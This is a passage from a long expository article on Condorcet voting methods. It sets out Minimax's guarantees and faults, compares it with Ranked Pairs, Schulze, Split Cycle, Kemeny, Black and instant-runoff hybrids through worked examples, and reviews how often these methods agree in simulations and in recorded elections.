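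The choice between margins and winning votes is harder, because each can produce an awkward result. Holliday and Pacuit object to winning votes because the measure can make a candidate lose by gaining supporters. Suppose 40 voters rank BCA, 30 rank CAB and 12 list only A. A beats B by 42 to 40, B beats C by 40 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 12. Under winning votes, C is elected because its defeat has the fewest winning votes. If three more people vote and rank CBA, B beats A by 43 to 42 and still beats C by 40 to 33. B is then the Condorcet winner, so C loses because of three extra voters who ranked it first. Minimax with margins elects B in both cases.

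Margins have a problem of their own. Suppose 35 voters rank A first and B second, 25 list only B, and 40 list only C. A beats B by 35 to 25, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 40 to 35. The margins version elects A, whose only defeat is by 5 votes. Yet 40 voters put C first, and only 35 ranked A at all. Winning votes elect B. With three candidates, they can never elect someone whom fewer voters ranked than put some other candidate first. (If 40 voters put C first and only 35 ranked A, then A loses to C with at least 40 votes against. C has no defeat unless B beats C, and in that case B can lose only to A, with at most 35 votes against.)

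Which fault matters more depends partly on what a blank ranking means. Under margins, a voter who leaves two candidates off the ballot counts as half a vote for each, while under winning votes that voter counts for neither. The rest of this section uses margins, which Ding and colleagues describe as the usual definition today.

### What Minimax guarantees

If a voter moves X up and leaves the other candidates in the same order, none of X's margins gets worse and no other candidate's Minimax score improves. A Minimax winner who gains support in this way therefore still wins. Instant runoff lacks this property. McCune calculates that if 2,000 Oakland voters who had ranked Resnick first and Hutchinson second had swapped the two, Hutchinson would have lost under instant runoff, because Resnick would have been eliminated first and Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson in the final round. Hutchinson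 would still have won under Minimax, because his loss to Manigo would have stayed the same and Resnick's loss to him would have grown.

The second kind of change is a new ballot. A method satisfies positive involvement if adding a voter who ranks the winner first never makes that candidate lose. Minimax satisfies it because the new ballot lowers the winner's score by exactly one and no other candidate's by more than one, so the winner still has the lowest score. Several other Condorcet methods fail this test even with three candidates. One of them elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the most first places. If a few new voters rank that leading candidate first and another candidate second, their second choice can become the Condorcet winner and be elected instead.

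Minimax also limits the effect of adding a losing candidate. Suppose X would win without Y in the race, and more voters prefer X to Y than the reverse. If Y enters and does not win, X still wins. X beats Y head-to-head, so X's score stays the same, and an extra contest can never lower another candidate's score. Holliday and Pacuit call this property immunity to spoilers.

Holliday and Pacuit define a spoiler more narrowly than most people do. If Resnick had not run in Oakland, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson, so Resnick was a spoiler in the everyday sense. Resnick beats Manigo head-to-head, however, so the case falls outside their definition. No Condorcet method can prevent such cases, because whoever wins a three-candidate cycle has lost head-to-head to another candidate, who would win if the third withdrew.

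The Minimax winner stays the same when every ballot is doubled, because every margin doubles, and when one ballot is added for each possible ranking, because no margin changes. Holliday and Pacuit used these modest requirements in a theorem about three-candidate elections. They also required positive involvement, a weak form of immunity to spoilers, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and that a winner whom one voter moves from last place to first becomes the only winner. Any method that meets all of these conditions must choose from among the Minimax winners.

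Brandt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different conditions. They considered Condorcet methods for three candidates whose result doesn't change when every ballot is doubled. Among these, Minimax and methods that break its ties are the only ones under which a voter can never get a better result by staying home. Anyone who accepts either set of conditions has a strong argument for Minimax with three candidates. The argument doesn't apply to elections with more candidates, where Minimax has faults that cannot occur with three.

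### What Minimax does not guarantee

Minimax's best-known fault is that it can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every contest. This can happen when those losses are narrow and the other candidates beat one another heavily in a cycle. It requires at least four candidates, because the cycle alone needs three. Because Minimax takes no account of how many contests a candidate lost, it can also elect someone outside the Smith set.

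A similar problem can arise when several similar candidates run in place of one. If a party that would have won with one candidate runs three, and the three beat one another by large margins in a cycle, each of them has a large defeat. A rival who loses narrowly to all three can then win.

Applying Minimax only to the candidates in the Smith set prevents a Condorcet loser from winning, but Holliday and Pacuit note that it violates positive involvement once there are four candidates. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* covers Condorcet methods that depend only on which margins are larger than which, and that elect a single candidate whenever there are no ties and no two margins are the same size. It proves that with four or more candidates, no such method can both satisfy positive involvement and never elect a Condorcet loser. Minimax is one of these methods,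 and it satisfies positive involvement.

Positive involvement protects only a voter's first choice, and a voter can still get a better result by staying home. Suppose B would win without a certain voter, who ranks ABCD. If B's worst defeat is against A and C's is against D, this voter's ballot makes B's worst defeat larger and C's smaller. C may then win instead of B, whom the voter prefers. This cannot happen with three candidates, because a ballot of ABC adds one to every margin against C and at most one to B's worst defeat.

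Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method has this fault when there are four or more candidates and enough voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows that Minimax has it with four or more candidates and seven or more voters, however ties are broken.

Minimax also fails reinforcement, the requirement that a candidate who wins in two separate groups of voters should win when the groups are combined. Brandt and colleagues give a short proof that every Condorcet method fails it. In the first group, two voters rank ABC, two rank BCA and two rank CAB, so Minimax declares a three-way tie. In the second, two voters rank ACB and one ranks CAB, which makes A the Condorcet winner. A is thus a winner in both groups. But among all nine voters, C beats A by 5 to 4 and beats B by 5 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner. (A method that breaks the first group's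 tie in favour of B or C fails on the same example with the candidates relabelled.)

Brandt and colleagues also found by computer that the conflict is unavoidable with eight voters, and that one way of breaking Minimax ties avoids it with up to seven. Defenders of Condorcet methods can reply that four of the first group's six voters prefer C to A, so its ballots are not neutral between the two. That preference counts again when the groups are combined.

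A stranger fault is reversal bias, in which Minimax elects the same candidate even after every voter's ranking is reversed. Suppose D wins or loses every contest by a few votes, while A, B and C beat one another by hundreds in a cycle. Reversing the ballots reverses the cycle but leaves D's margins small, so D wins both times. This cannot happen with three candidates and no tied or equal margins. If the three form a cycle, the candidate who originally won the closest contest has the smallest defeat after the reversal and becomes the new winner.

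### How large the smallest worst defeat can be

*On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence* describes another way to find the Minimax winners when ballots are complete. A candidate is eliminated if at least a certain share of voters prefers some rival to them. If the threshold is unanimity, almost no candidates are eliminated. As the threshold falls, more are eliminated, and the last ones left are the Minimax winners. How bad a Minimax winner's worst defeat can be therefore depends on how far the threshold can fall before no candidates are left.

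With m candidates and complete ballots, at least one candidate is always undefeated if a defeat requires more than (m − 1)/m of the voters, a limit due to Joseph Greenberg. The limit is two thirds for three candidates and 90 percent for ten. If every candidate had such a defeat, the defeats would contain a cycle. But as in the three-candidate case, no voter can agree with every link of a cycle, so the weakest link has the support of at most (m − 1)/m of the voters. Ballots divided equally among the rotations of a single ranking reach the limit.

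In a spatial model, the limit can be much lower, and it does not rise with the number of candidates. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved that if voters' attitudes are similar enough, majorities of 64 percent or more can never form a cycle. Their result rests on two assumptions:

- A condition on how each voter ranks options, which voters meet if they all prefer the nearer of two positions and measure distance in the same way.
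- A condition on how voters are spread out. The density of voters must be concave over a region without holes or dents, which means that the density halfway between any two points of the region is at least the average of the densities at those points. Voters spread evenly over a disc or a triangle meet this condition, and voters in separate clusters do not.

The reasoning resembles Potthoff's proof for symmetric electorates, with the mean position of all voters, G, in place of the centre of symmetry. Under the second assumption, any straight line through G (or any flat boundary, if there are more than two issues) has at least 1/e of the voters, or 36.8 percent, on each side. So at most 63.2 percent can be on one side, which Caplin and Nalebuff round up to 64 percent.

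Suppose X beats Y with 64 percent of the vote. X's supporters are all on X's side of the perpendicular bisector between the two candidates. If G were on Y's side, a line through G parallel to the bisector would have all of X's supporters on one side, so they could make up at most 63.2 percent of voters. G must therefore be on X's side, which means it is nearer to X than to Y. Since every victory of this size goes to the candidate nearer to the mean, such victories cannot form a cycle.

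The candidate nearest to the mean therefore never loses by 64 to 36 or worse, however many candidates there are. The Minimax winner's worst defeat is no larger than that candidate's, so it is also smaller than 64 to 36, a margin of 28 percent of the voters. If every position is available, the same limit applies to the Minimax position, the point whose worst defeat is smallest.

The actual figure is often lower. Suppose voters are spread evenly over a triangle. A line through the mean, parallel to one side, leaves 4/9 of the area on one side and 5/9 on the other. A rival just beyond the line, on the larger side, can win up to 5/9 of the votes, or 55.6 percent, against a candidate at the mean. No position in the triangle has a smaller worst defeat. With three issues and voters spread evenly over a tetrahedron, the figure is 57.8 percent, and it approaches 63.2 percent as issues are added. With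 one issue, the Minimax position is the median, which never loses.

A concave density is a demanding assumption that fails even for the normal distribution, whose tails are convex. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later replaced this assumption with a more general condition that the normal distribution meets, and showed that the mean voter's favourite position is still unbeatable if a challenger needs 64 percent of the vote to win.

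Neither version of the bound covers some electorates, such as the earlier one with three separate clusters, where each defeat was by about two to one, or more than 64 percent. With only three voters at the corners of a triangle, every position loses to some other by 2 to 1. But if there are two clusters that mirror each other, Potthoff's proof applies and a candidate at the midpoint never loses. The bound also applies to voters' preferences, so it may not hold for the ballots they cast if many of them leave candidates off.

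## How other Condorcet methods resolve a cycle

Minimax scores each candidate only by the size of their worst defeat. Other Condorcet methods also use victories, chains of victories or first-place rankings. With four or more candidates, these methods can elect different people from the same ballots. Suppose 27 voters rank four candidates as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | BCAD |
| 5 | ABCD |
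| 5 | DCAB |
| 3 | DABC |
| 3 | DBCA |
| 2 | CABD |
| 1 | CADB |
| 1 | CDAB |

A beats B by 7, B beats C by 9, and C beats A by 11, which makes a cycle. D loses to A by 3, to B by 1 and to C by 5. These margins come from an example in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, and the ballots above are one of many sets that produce them. The Minimax scores are 5 for D, 7 for B, 9 for C and 11 for A, so Minimax elects D, even though D loses every head-to-head contest. Each of the other three candidates wins under some other Condorcet method.

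The table sorts the methods by the information they use and shows whom they elect here.

| Information used | Method | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Who beats whom | Copeland | A, B and C tie |
| Order of the margins | Minimax | D |
| Order of the margins | Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | B |
| Size of the margins | Kemeny | B |
| Size of the margins | Black | C |
| Full ballots | Instant-runoff hybrids | A or B |

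Suppose B beat C by 101 instead of 9 and C beat A by 103 instead of 11. The margins would still be in the same order, so Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle would elect the same candidates as before, but Black's method would elect B instead of C.

### Ranked Pairs

Nicolaus Tideman published Ranked Pairs in 1987. It has three steps:

1. List the head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest.
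2. Go down the list and keep each victory, unless it would complete a cycle with victories already kept.
3. Rank the candidates according to the victories kept, and elect the one at the top.

| Victory | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 11 | Keep |
| B over C | 9 | Keep |
| A over B | 7 | Drop, because B is already above C and C above A |
| C over D | 5 | Keep |
| A over D | 3 | Keep |
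| B over D | 1 | Keep |

The final ranking is B, C, A, D, so B wins. D's losses are the smallest in the election, but Ranked Pairs keeps all three because none of them creates a cycle.

### The Schulze method

The Schulze method, sometimes called Beat Path, compares candidates through chains of victories, called paths. In a path from X to Y, X beats someone, who beats someone else, and so on until someone beats Y. A path is only as strong as its narrowest victory. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. The winner is a candidate with no one ranked above them.

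Each row below shows the strength of the strongest paths from one candidate to the others.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 9 | | 9 | 5 |
| C | 11 | 7 | | 5 |
| D | none | none | none | |

A beats B directly by 7. But B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 11, so B has a path to A of strength 9, and B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because B's path to C has strength 9 and C's path to B has strength 7. D beats nobody, so it has no path to anyone, and B wins.

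*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes the Schulze method as a slight modification of Minimax and proves that at least one candidate always qualifies as a winner. Schulze also gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates. By his count, more than 200 organisations with over 4 million members use the method, including the Debian software project and several countries' Pirate Parties. The method can use either winning votes or margins, and as with Minimax, this choice can change the winner when voters leave candidates unranked.

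### Split Cycle

Split Cycle drops the smallest victory in every cycle at the same time, then elects whoever has no remaining defeats. The 27 ballots contain only one cycle, and its smallest victory is A's win over B. Once that is dropped, B is the only undefeated candidate.

Split Cycle can leave several candidates undefeated and then needs a tiebreaker. Harrison-Trainor's simulations of large impartial-culture electorates found more than one Split Cycle winner in 3.2 percent of elections with five candidates and 32 percent of those with 20. *Split Cycle* proves that the winners under Ranked Pairs and Schulze are always among the Split Cycle winners, so all three methods elect the same candidate when there is only one Split Cycle winner.

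When an election has several cycles, Ranked Pairs and Schulze can disagree. *p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) illustrates Ranked Pairs with an election in which A beats C by 11, C beats D by 9, D beats A by 7, B beats C by 5, B beats D by 3 and A beats B by 1. Ranked Pairs keeps the first two victories and drops D's win over A, which would complete a cycle. A's one-vote win over B conflicts with none of the victories kept, so A wins.

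The Schulze method elects B from the same margins. B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, which gives B a path to A with a strength of 5. The strongest path from A to B is A's direct win, with a strength of 1. Schulze differs from Ranked Pairs here because it counts D's win over A as part of a path, while Ranked Pairs drops that win. Minimax also elects B, and Split Cycle declares a tie between A and B.

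Supporters of A can object that Schulze ranks B above A even though a majority prefers A to B. *Split Cycle* makes a similar objection and argues that one candidate should eliminate another only by beating them directly. Supporters of B can reply that B's only loss was by one vote, while A lost to D by seven.

### Copeland, Kemeny and Black

Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. In the 27-voter election, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none. With four candidates and no head-to-head ties, Copeland's method always produces a tie when there is no Condorcet winner, because at least two candidates lead with two wins each. With five candidates, Harrison-Trainor's probabilities imply that it picks a single winner in about one in seven of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

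Holliday proposes breaking these ties by electing the tied candidate with the smallest loss, which here is B. This differs from Minimax because it compares the number of wins first. If A has one loss, by 6 votes, and B has two, by 4 and by 2, Copeland's method favours A and Minimax favours B. Either could be considered the closest to being a Condorcet winner, since A needs to reverse only one result but B needs fewer new voters.

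For every possible ranking of the candidates, Kemeny's method adds up the margins of the victories that the ranking contradicts. It then chooses the ranking with the smallest total. For the 27 ballots, it chooses BCAD, which contradicts only A's win over B, for a total of 7. ABCD contradicts C's win over A, for a total of 11. There are 24 rankings to check with four candidates and more than 3.6 million with ten.

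Aazami and Bray show that Kemeny and Ranked Pairs belong to the same family. Each method in the family raises the margin of every victory that a ranking contradicts to the power p, adds the results, and chooses the ranking with the smallest sum. When p is 1, this is Kemeny's method. When p is close to 0, every contradicted victory counts about the same, so the method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest victories, which is Slater's rule. When p is large enough, the largest margin outweighs all the others combined, and the result is the same as Ranked Pairs if no two margins are equal.

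Suppose one ranking contradicts a single margin of 10 and another contradicts margins of 8 and 4. Kemeny chooses the first because its contradicted margins add up to 10 rather than 12. Squaring the margins before adding them (p = 2) makes the second ranking better, with a total of 80 rather than 100, and Ranked Pairs also chooses the second.

Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. On complete ballots, the Borda count ranks candidates by the sum of their margins, counting losses as negative. C's margins are +11, +5 and −9, for a total of +7. B has +3, A has −1 and D has −9, so C wins. A candidate who loses every contest, however narrowly, has a negative total, so D could not win under Black's method. With five candidates, Black's method can elect someone outside the Smith set. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D by one vote, D can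 have the highest total by beating a fifth candidate, E, by a thousand votes.

### Hybrids with instant runoff

Some Condorcet methods resolve cycles by eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places, as instant runoff does. Green-Armytage, in *Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods*, compares four of them, which he names after their inventors or their procedure:

- Benham: eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, and repeat until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.
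- Woodall: run an ordinary instant runoff, and elect the member of the Smith set who lasts longest.
- Smith-AV: remove everyone outside the Smith set, then run an instant runoff.
- Tideman: remove everyone outside the Smith set, eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, and repeat both steps until one candidate is left.

In the 27-voter election, D has 11 first places, B has 7, A has 5 and C has 4. Benham's method eliminates C, after which A beats both B and D and wins. An instant runoff eliminates C, then B, then D, so Woodall's method also elects A. The other two methods first remove D, who is outside the Smith set. That leaves B with 10 first places, C with 9 and A with 8, so they eliminate A, and B beats C and wins.

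Green-Armytage says the four methods choose the same winner in the vast majority of cases, so this two-against-two split is unusual. He thinks all four methods deserve strong consideration where voters are likely to vote tactically.

### Why most methods agree with three candidates

With three candidates and no ties, each candidate in a cycle wins one contest and loses one. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, and X's win over Y is the narrowest. Y then has the smallest loss, so Minimax elects Y. So do four of the other methods, provided that no two margins are equal:

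- Ranked Pairs keeps the two larger victories and drops X's win over Y, leaving Y at the top.
- Under Schulze, Y's path to X through Z is stronger than X's direct win over Y. Z's only path to Y goes through X, so it is weaker than Y's direct win over Z.
- Split Cycle drops X's win over Y, so Y is undefeated.
- Kemeny has to contradict at least one victory, and the cheapest to contradict is X's win over Y.

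This is Condorcet's own rule for three candidates. Holliday and Pacuit see their theorem about Minimax as supporting this common solution, not just Minimax. Holliday's version of Copeland gives the same result, because all three candidates tie with one win each and the tie goes to the one with the smallest loss.

Copeland's method without a tiebreaker does not reduce to Condorcet's rule, because it counts a narrow loss the same as a heavy one and so produces a three-way tie. Black's method differs because it also gives credit for large victories. Instant-runoff hybrids differ because they depend on first-place votes, which the margins do not determine.

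The two American elections without a Condorcet winner show both differences. For Oakland, Black's method can use the sum of each candidate's margins, which treats unranked candidates as tied. Hutchinson's total is +253 (299 − 46) and Resnick's is +258 (557 − 299), so Black's method elects Resnick. McCune's slightly different margins give the same result. Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and Kemeny all elect Hutchinson.

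In Minneapolis, those five methods elect Arab if they use margins, and so does Black's method. The hybrids elect Worlobah because they eliminate Gordon, the only candidate who beat Worlobah. Gordon had the fewest first places (2,800, against 2,879 for Worlobah and 3,236 for Arab). In a three-candidate cycle, instant runoff always elects the candidate who lost to the one it eliminates, however large that loss was.

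Under the hybrids, two elections with identical margins can have different winners. In Condorcet's 60-ballot example, C has the fewest first places, with 18, so the hybrids eliminate C and elect A. Adding 10 voters who rank CAB and 10 who rank BAC changes no margin, because the two rankings are opposites and cancel out. But A now has the fewest first places, with 23, so the hybrids eliminate A and elect B. Minimax elects B in both elections.

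### When Minimax leaves the Smith set

Members of the Smith set beat everyone outside it, so they can lose only to each other. Minimax elects a candidate from outside the set when that candidate's worst loss is smaller than every member's. In the 27-voter example, the Smith set is A, B and C. Their worst losses are 11, 7 and 9, while D's is 5, so minimax elects D.

Minimax can elect a candidate outside the Smith set only if that candidate loses to every member of the set by less than any member's worst loss. With four candidates, such a winner loses every contest, but with more, the winner may beat others outside the set. Harrison-Trainor's theorem about impartial culture implies that Minimax's chance of electing a candidate who loses every contest stays positive, however large the electorate.

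The theorem does not give the size of that chance, but Harrison-Trainor's figures for four candidates limit it. Only 8.5 percent of elections have a three-candidate cycle above a candidate who loses to all three. The six margins can come in 720 orders, and the loser's three defeats are all smaller than the cycle's three margins in only 36 of them. If all orders were equally likely, the chance would be about 0.4 percent, but it should be lower because large cyclic margins are especially unlikely under impartial culture. In spatial models where cycles disappear as the electorate grows, this failure disappears too.

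Of the Condorcet methods compared in *Stable Voting* (2021), only Minimax can elect a candidate who loses every contest. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) argues that this fault can be excused. In a well-known example against Minimax, which the paper takes from Dan Felsenthal, the winner loses to each rival by a single vote. The defence is also somewhat persuasive in the 27-voter election, where D would become the Condorcet winner with six new voters who put D first, while B would need eight, C ten and A twelve.

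The objection is that D is not part of the cycle. Majority preferences among A, B and C are cyclic, but a majority prefers each of the three to D. In this electorate, 14 of the 27 voters rank D last.

The simplest repair is to apply Minimax only within the Smith set. This removes D, and Minimax then elects B. If Minimax already elects a member of the Smith set, the repaired method elects the same candidate, because members lose only to each other and removing outsiders doesn't change their scores. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023) mentions this repair, along with running an instant runoff within the Smith set.

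The repaired method violates positive involvement. Suppose the cycle is the same as before but D loses to A, B and C by one vote each. The repaired method elects B. If two more people vote and both rank BDCA, D beats A and C by one vote each. Because A still beats B, D enters the Smith set. D's only loss is to B by 3, while B loses to A by 5, so the two new ballots change the winner from B to D even though both rank B first.

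Ordinary Minimax avoids this problem by electing D both times. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle elect B both times, but in other elections, gaining first-place supporters can make a candidate lose under Ranked Pairs or Schulze. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* shows why none of these methods has every advantage. Split Cycle never elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, and new first-place votes never make a candidate lose under it, but it sometimes leaves more than one winner even when no margins are tied.

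## How often Condorcet methods elect different candidates

Theorists constructed most of the known elections in which Condorcet methods differ, so those examples are no guide to how often the methods differ in practice. The case for expecting them to agree has three premises:

1. Every Condorcet method elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.
2. Most elections have a Condorcet winner.
3. When there is none, the methods still often elect the same candidate.

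If the first premise holds, the share of all elections in which two methods disagree is the share without a Condorcet winner multiplied by how often the methods disagree in those elections. For example, if 0.5 percent of elections have no Condorcet winner and two methods disagree in 10 percent of those, they disagree in 0.05 percent of all elections, or 1 in 2,000.

The table keeps the illustrative 10 percent and changes only the share of elections without a Condorcet winner.

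| Elections | No Condorcet winner | Methods differ in |
|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Scottish council elections | 1.3% | 1 in 760 |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service polls | 26.4% | 1 in 38 |
| Impartial culture, ten candidates | 48.9% | 1 in 20 |

In the first row, 99.5 percent of elections have a Condorcet winner, so the two methods would agree in that share of elections even if they never agreed in the rest. In the last row, the same assumption would have them agree only about half the time. The expectation that Condorcet methods agree under impartial culture with ten candidates therefore needs evidence that they agree when a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner.

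Boehmer and Schaar measured how far agreement falls without a Condorcet winner, using their 15-candidate elections built from sports results, music charts and similar rankings. They compared plurality, plurality with a runoff between the top two, instant runoff, the Borda count and Copeland's method. Pairs of methods elected the same candidate in 74 to 96 percent of all the elections. In the 14 percent without a Condorcet winner, the rate of agreement was 27 to 48 percentage points lower for every pair but one. (Instant runoff and plurality with a runoff, which work in much the same way, still agreed 82 percent of the time.)

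Those drops understate the difference, because the overall figures include the elections without a Condorcet winner. The gap between elections with a Condorcet winner and elections without one is about 31 to 56 points. However, Copeland's is the only Condorcet method of the five, so the study does not measure how often two Condorcet methods elect different candidates.

### When a Condorcet method misses the Condorcet winner

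The first premise can fail when voters leave candidates unranked. Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, always elects the Condorcet winner when every ballot is complete. In that case, a candidate's Borda score depends only on the sum of their pairwise margins. This sum is positive for a Condorcet winner and averages zero across the candidates, so the Condorcet winner never has the lowest score.

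Calia and colleagues ran Baldwin's method on recorded ballots and gave unranked candidates no points, so a Condorcet winner whom many voters left off their ballots could have the lowest score. Their data included 452 single-seat political elections. Baldwin's method elected the Condorcet winner in 94.2 percent of those that had one, and instant runoff, which is not a Condorcet method, did so in 98.4 percent.

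One of the misses was the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, which had 13,318 voters. James Bray beat every rival head-to-head. He beat the closest one by 51 percent to 49 among the voters who ranked at least one of the two. That rival appeared on 10,914 ballots and Bray on 10,710, and both Baldwin's method and the Borda count would have elected the rival.

The failure comes from how the count scores unranked candidates. If they share a ballot's remaining points equally, Borda scores are again determined by the pairwise margins. McCune and Wilson cite a proof that a Condorcet winner cannot then have the lowest score, so Baldwin's method would never eliminate one. Two programs described as using "a Condorcet method" can therefore elect different candidates even when there is a Condorcet winner, if they score truncated ballots differently.

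The success of instant runoff in these elections is also a reason to be cautious about high agreement rates. Many recorded elections are lopsided, and almost any method elects the obvious favourite. For example, Calia and colleagues' collection includes the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after his last rival withdrew. Calia and colleagues found that methods disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie.

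### Agreement inside a cycle

Schulze measured how often Minimax, the Schulze method, Ranked Pairs and River agree when every candidate is part of a cycle. River, by Jobst Heitzig, goes through the victories from largest to smallest, as Ranked Pairs does, but also skips a victory if it has already kept another victory over the same candidate.

In each trial, candidate 1 beats candidate 2, 2 beats 3, and so on, and the last candidate beats candidate 1. Coin flips decide the other contests, and the victories are ranked by size at random. No two margins are equal, so each method always elects a single winner. Schulze ran a million trials for each number of candidates. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the methods elected the same candidate.

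| Candidates in the cycle | Minimax and Schulze | Schulze and Ranked Pairs | Minimax and Ranked Pairs | Ranked Pairs and River | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 93.0 | 80.9 |
| 5 | 93.2 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 72.9 |
| 6 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 65.2 |
| 8 | 91.8 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 70.8 | 45.0 |
| 20 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 35.3 | 48.9 | 23.8 |

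Minimax and the Schulze method elect the same candidate in over 90 percent of cycles of any size, because they can differ only if some of the other candidates form a cycle in which every victory is larger than the Minimax winner's worst loss. Suppose Minimax elects X, whose worst loss is by s votes. Every other candidate has lost to somebody by more than s. From any rival Y, we can therefore step to someone who beat Y by more than s, then to someone who beat that candidate by more than s, and so on, until we reach X or return to a candidate we have already visited. If we reach X, then X has a path to Y that is stronger than s. No path to X is stronger than s, because every such path ends with a victory over X, so the Schulze method ranks X above Y. If we never reach X, the steps contain a cycle of X's rivals in which every victory is by more than s.

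With four candidates, we can work out exactly how often this happens in Schulze's trials. X's three rivals must form a cycle, and X's three contests must have the smallest three of the six margins. If every order of the margins is equally likely, any given candidate has a 1 in 20 chance of meeting the second condition. X must also lose the contest with the largest of its three margins, because otherwise X has a strong enough path into the cycle to win under both methods.

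In a cycle through four candidates, exactly two of them have three rivals who form a cycle. One of the two has lost one contest, so the chance that its largest margin is a loss is 1/3. The other has lost two, so its chance is 2/3. The chance of disagreement is therefore (1/20) × (1/3 + 2/3), or 5 percent. In the simulation, the two methods differed in 4.98 percent of trials.

As more candidates join the cycle, there are more victories larger than X's worst loss, so X almost always has strong paths to every other candidate. This is why agreement between Minimax and the Schulze method rises again above eight candidates and reaches 99 percent at 100 candidates.

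Ranked Pairs agrees with Minimax less often in bigger cycles, and in only about half of those with ten candidates. It ignores even a very large loss if that loss conflicts with larger victories, and a bigger cycle has more chains of victories that can cause such a conflict. The Schulze method falls between the two. When Minimax and Ranked Pairs elected the same candidate, the Schulze method always did too with four or five candidates. With more candidates, it elected someone else in at most about 1,600 trials per million.

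With six candidates, the four methods can elect four different people. In an example by Schulze with 97 voters, the pairwise victories are D over E by 29 votes, F over A by 27, A over E by 25, B over E by 23, E over F by 21, F over D by 19, D over B by 17, B over C by 15, E over C by 13, D over A by 11, C over A by 9, A over B by 7, C over D by 5, F over B by 3 and C over F by 1.

- Minimax elects C, whose worst loss is by 15, to B.
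- The Schulze method elects B. B lost to D by 17, but B's path to D through E and F has a strength of 19.
- Ranked Pairs elects F. It drops F's loss to E because it has already kept F over A and A over E.
- River elects D. It skips A's win over E because E already has a defeat, so it can keep E over F. It then drops D's loss to F, which would complete a cycle with D over E and E over F.

Four-way splits are rare. They occurred in 61 of the million six-candidate trials and 1,320 of the million ten-candidate trials.

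These rates describe elections in which the cycle includes every candidate. In a ten-candidate election without a Condorcet winner, the Smith set may have only three or four members. Candidates outside it don't affect who wins under Ranked Pairs, Schulze or River, so the rate for these methods depends on the size of the Smith set. If it has three members, the three methods always agree. Under impartial culture, 49 percent of ten-candidate elections have no Condorcet winner. Multiplying that by the 47 percent disagreement between Minimax and Ranked Pairs gives 23 percent, but the true figure should be well below that because many of the cycles include fewer than ten candidates.

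### Simulations that include elections with a Condorcet winner

Schulze also reports simulations that Wright published in 2009. They include all elections, not only those with cycles, and the table shows the percentage in which two methods elected different candidates.

| Candidates | Minimax and Schulze | Schulze and Ranked Pairs | Minimax and Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
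| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

Minimax again agrees with Schulze's method most often, and Schulze cites four other researchers whose simulations had the same result, including Eric Pacuit in 2021. With three candidates, these methods always agree because they all elect the candidate with the smallest loss.

Minimax and Ranked Pairs disagreed in 10.9 percent of Wright's seven-candidate elections. Both methods elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so at least 10.9 percent of those elections had none. That is far above the rate in spatial models with large electorates or in recorded public elections.

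Cycles may even have been more common in Wright's elections than under impartial culture. *Split Cycle* shows that Ranked Pairs and Schulze can elect different candidates only when Split Cycle has more than one winner, which happened in 3.2 percent of Harrison-Trainor's five-candidate elections. Wright found that the two methods differed in 4 percent of elections. Either cycles were more common in Wright's elections than in Harrison-Trainor's, or Wright's electorates were small enough for ties to matter.

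Impartial culture produces many cycles, and about 25 percent of five-candidate elections under it have no Condorcet winner. The 3.2 percent figure therefore implies that Ranked Pairs and Schulze elect the same candidate in at least 87 percent of those elections. With 20 candidates, the figure is 32 percent instead of 3.2 percent, so the two methods could disagree much more often.

### Sixteen recorded elections without a Condorcet winner

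Todd and Volić list the winner under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze for each of their 16 public elections without a Condorcet winner. The three methods elect the same candidate in each of the 14 elections without a Minimax tie.

This is the best direct evidence that the choice among these methods rarely matters in public elections, but it is limited. In Oakland, Minneapolis and Aberdeenshire, the top cycle has three members, so Ranked Pairs and Schulze cannot differ, and Minimax can differ only by electing someone from outside the cycle. The sample is also small. If the methods disagreed in 19 percent of elections without a Condorcet winner, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no disagreement in 14. Even at that rate, they would disagree in about 1 election in 600 overall, because 16 of the 1,936 elections in the collections (0.8 percent) lack a Condorcet winner.

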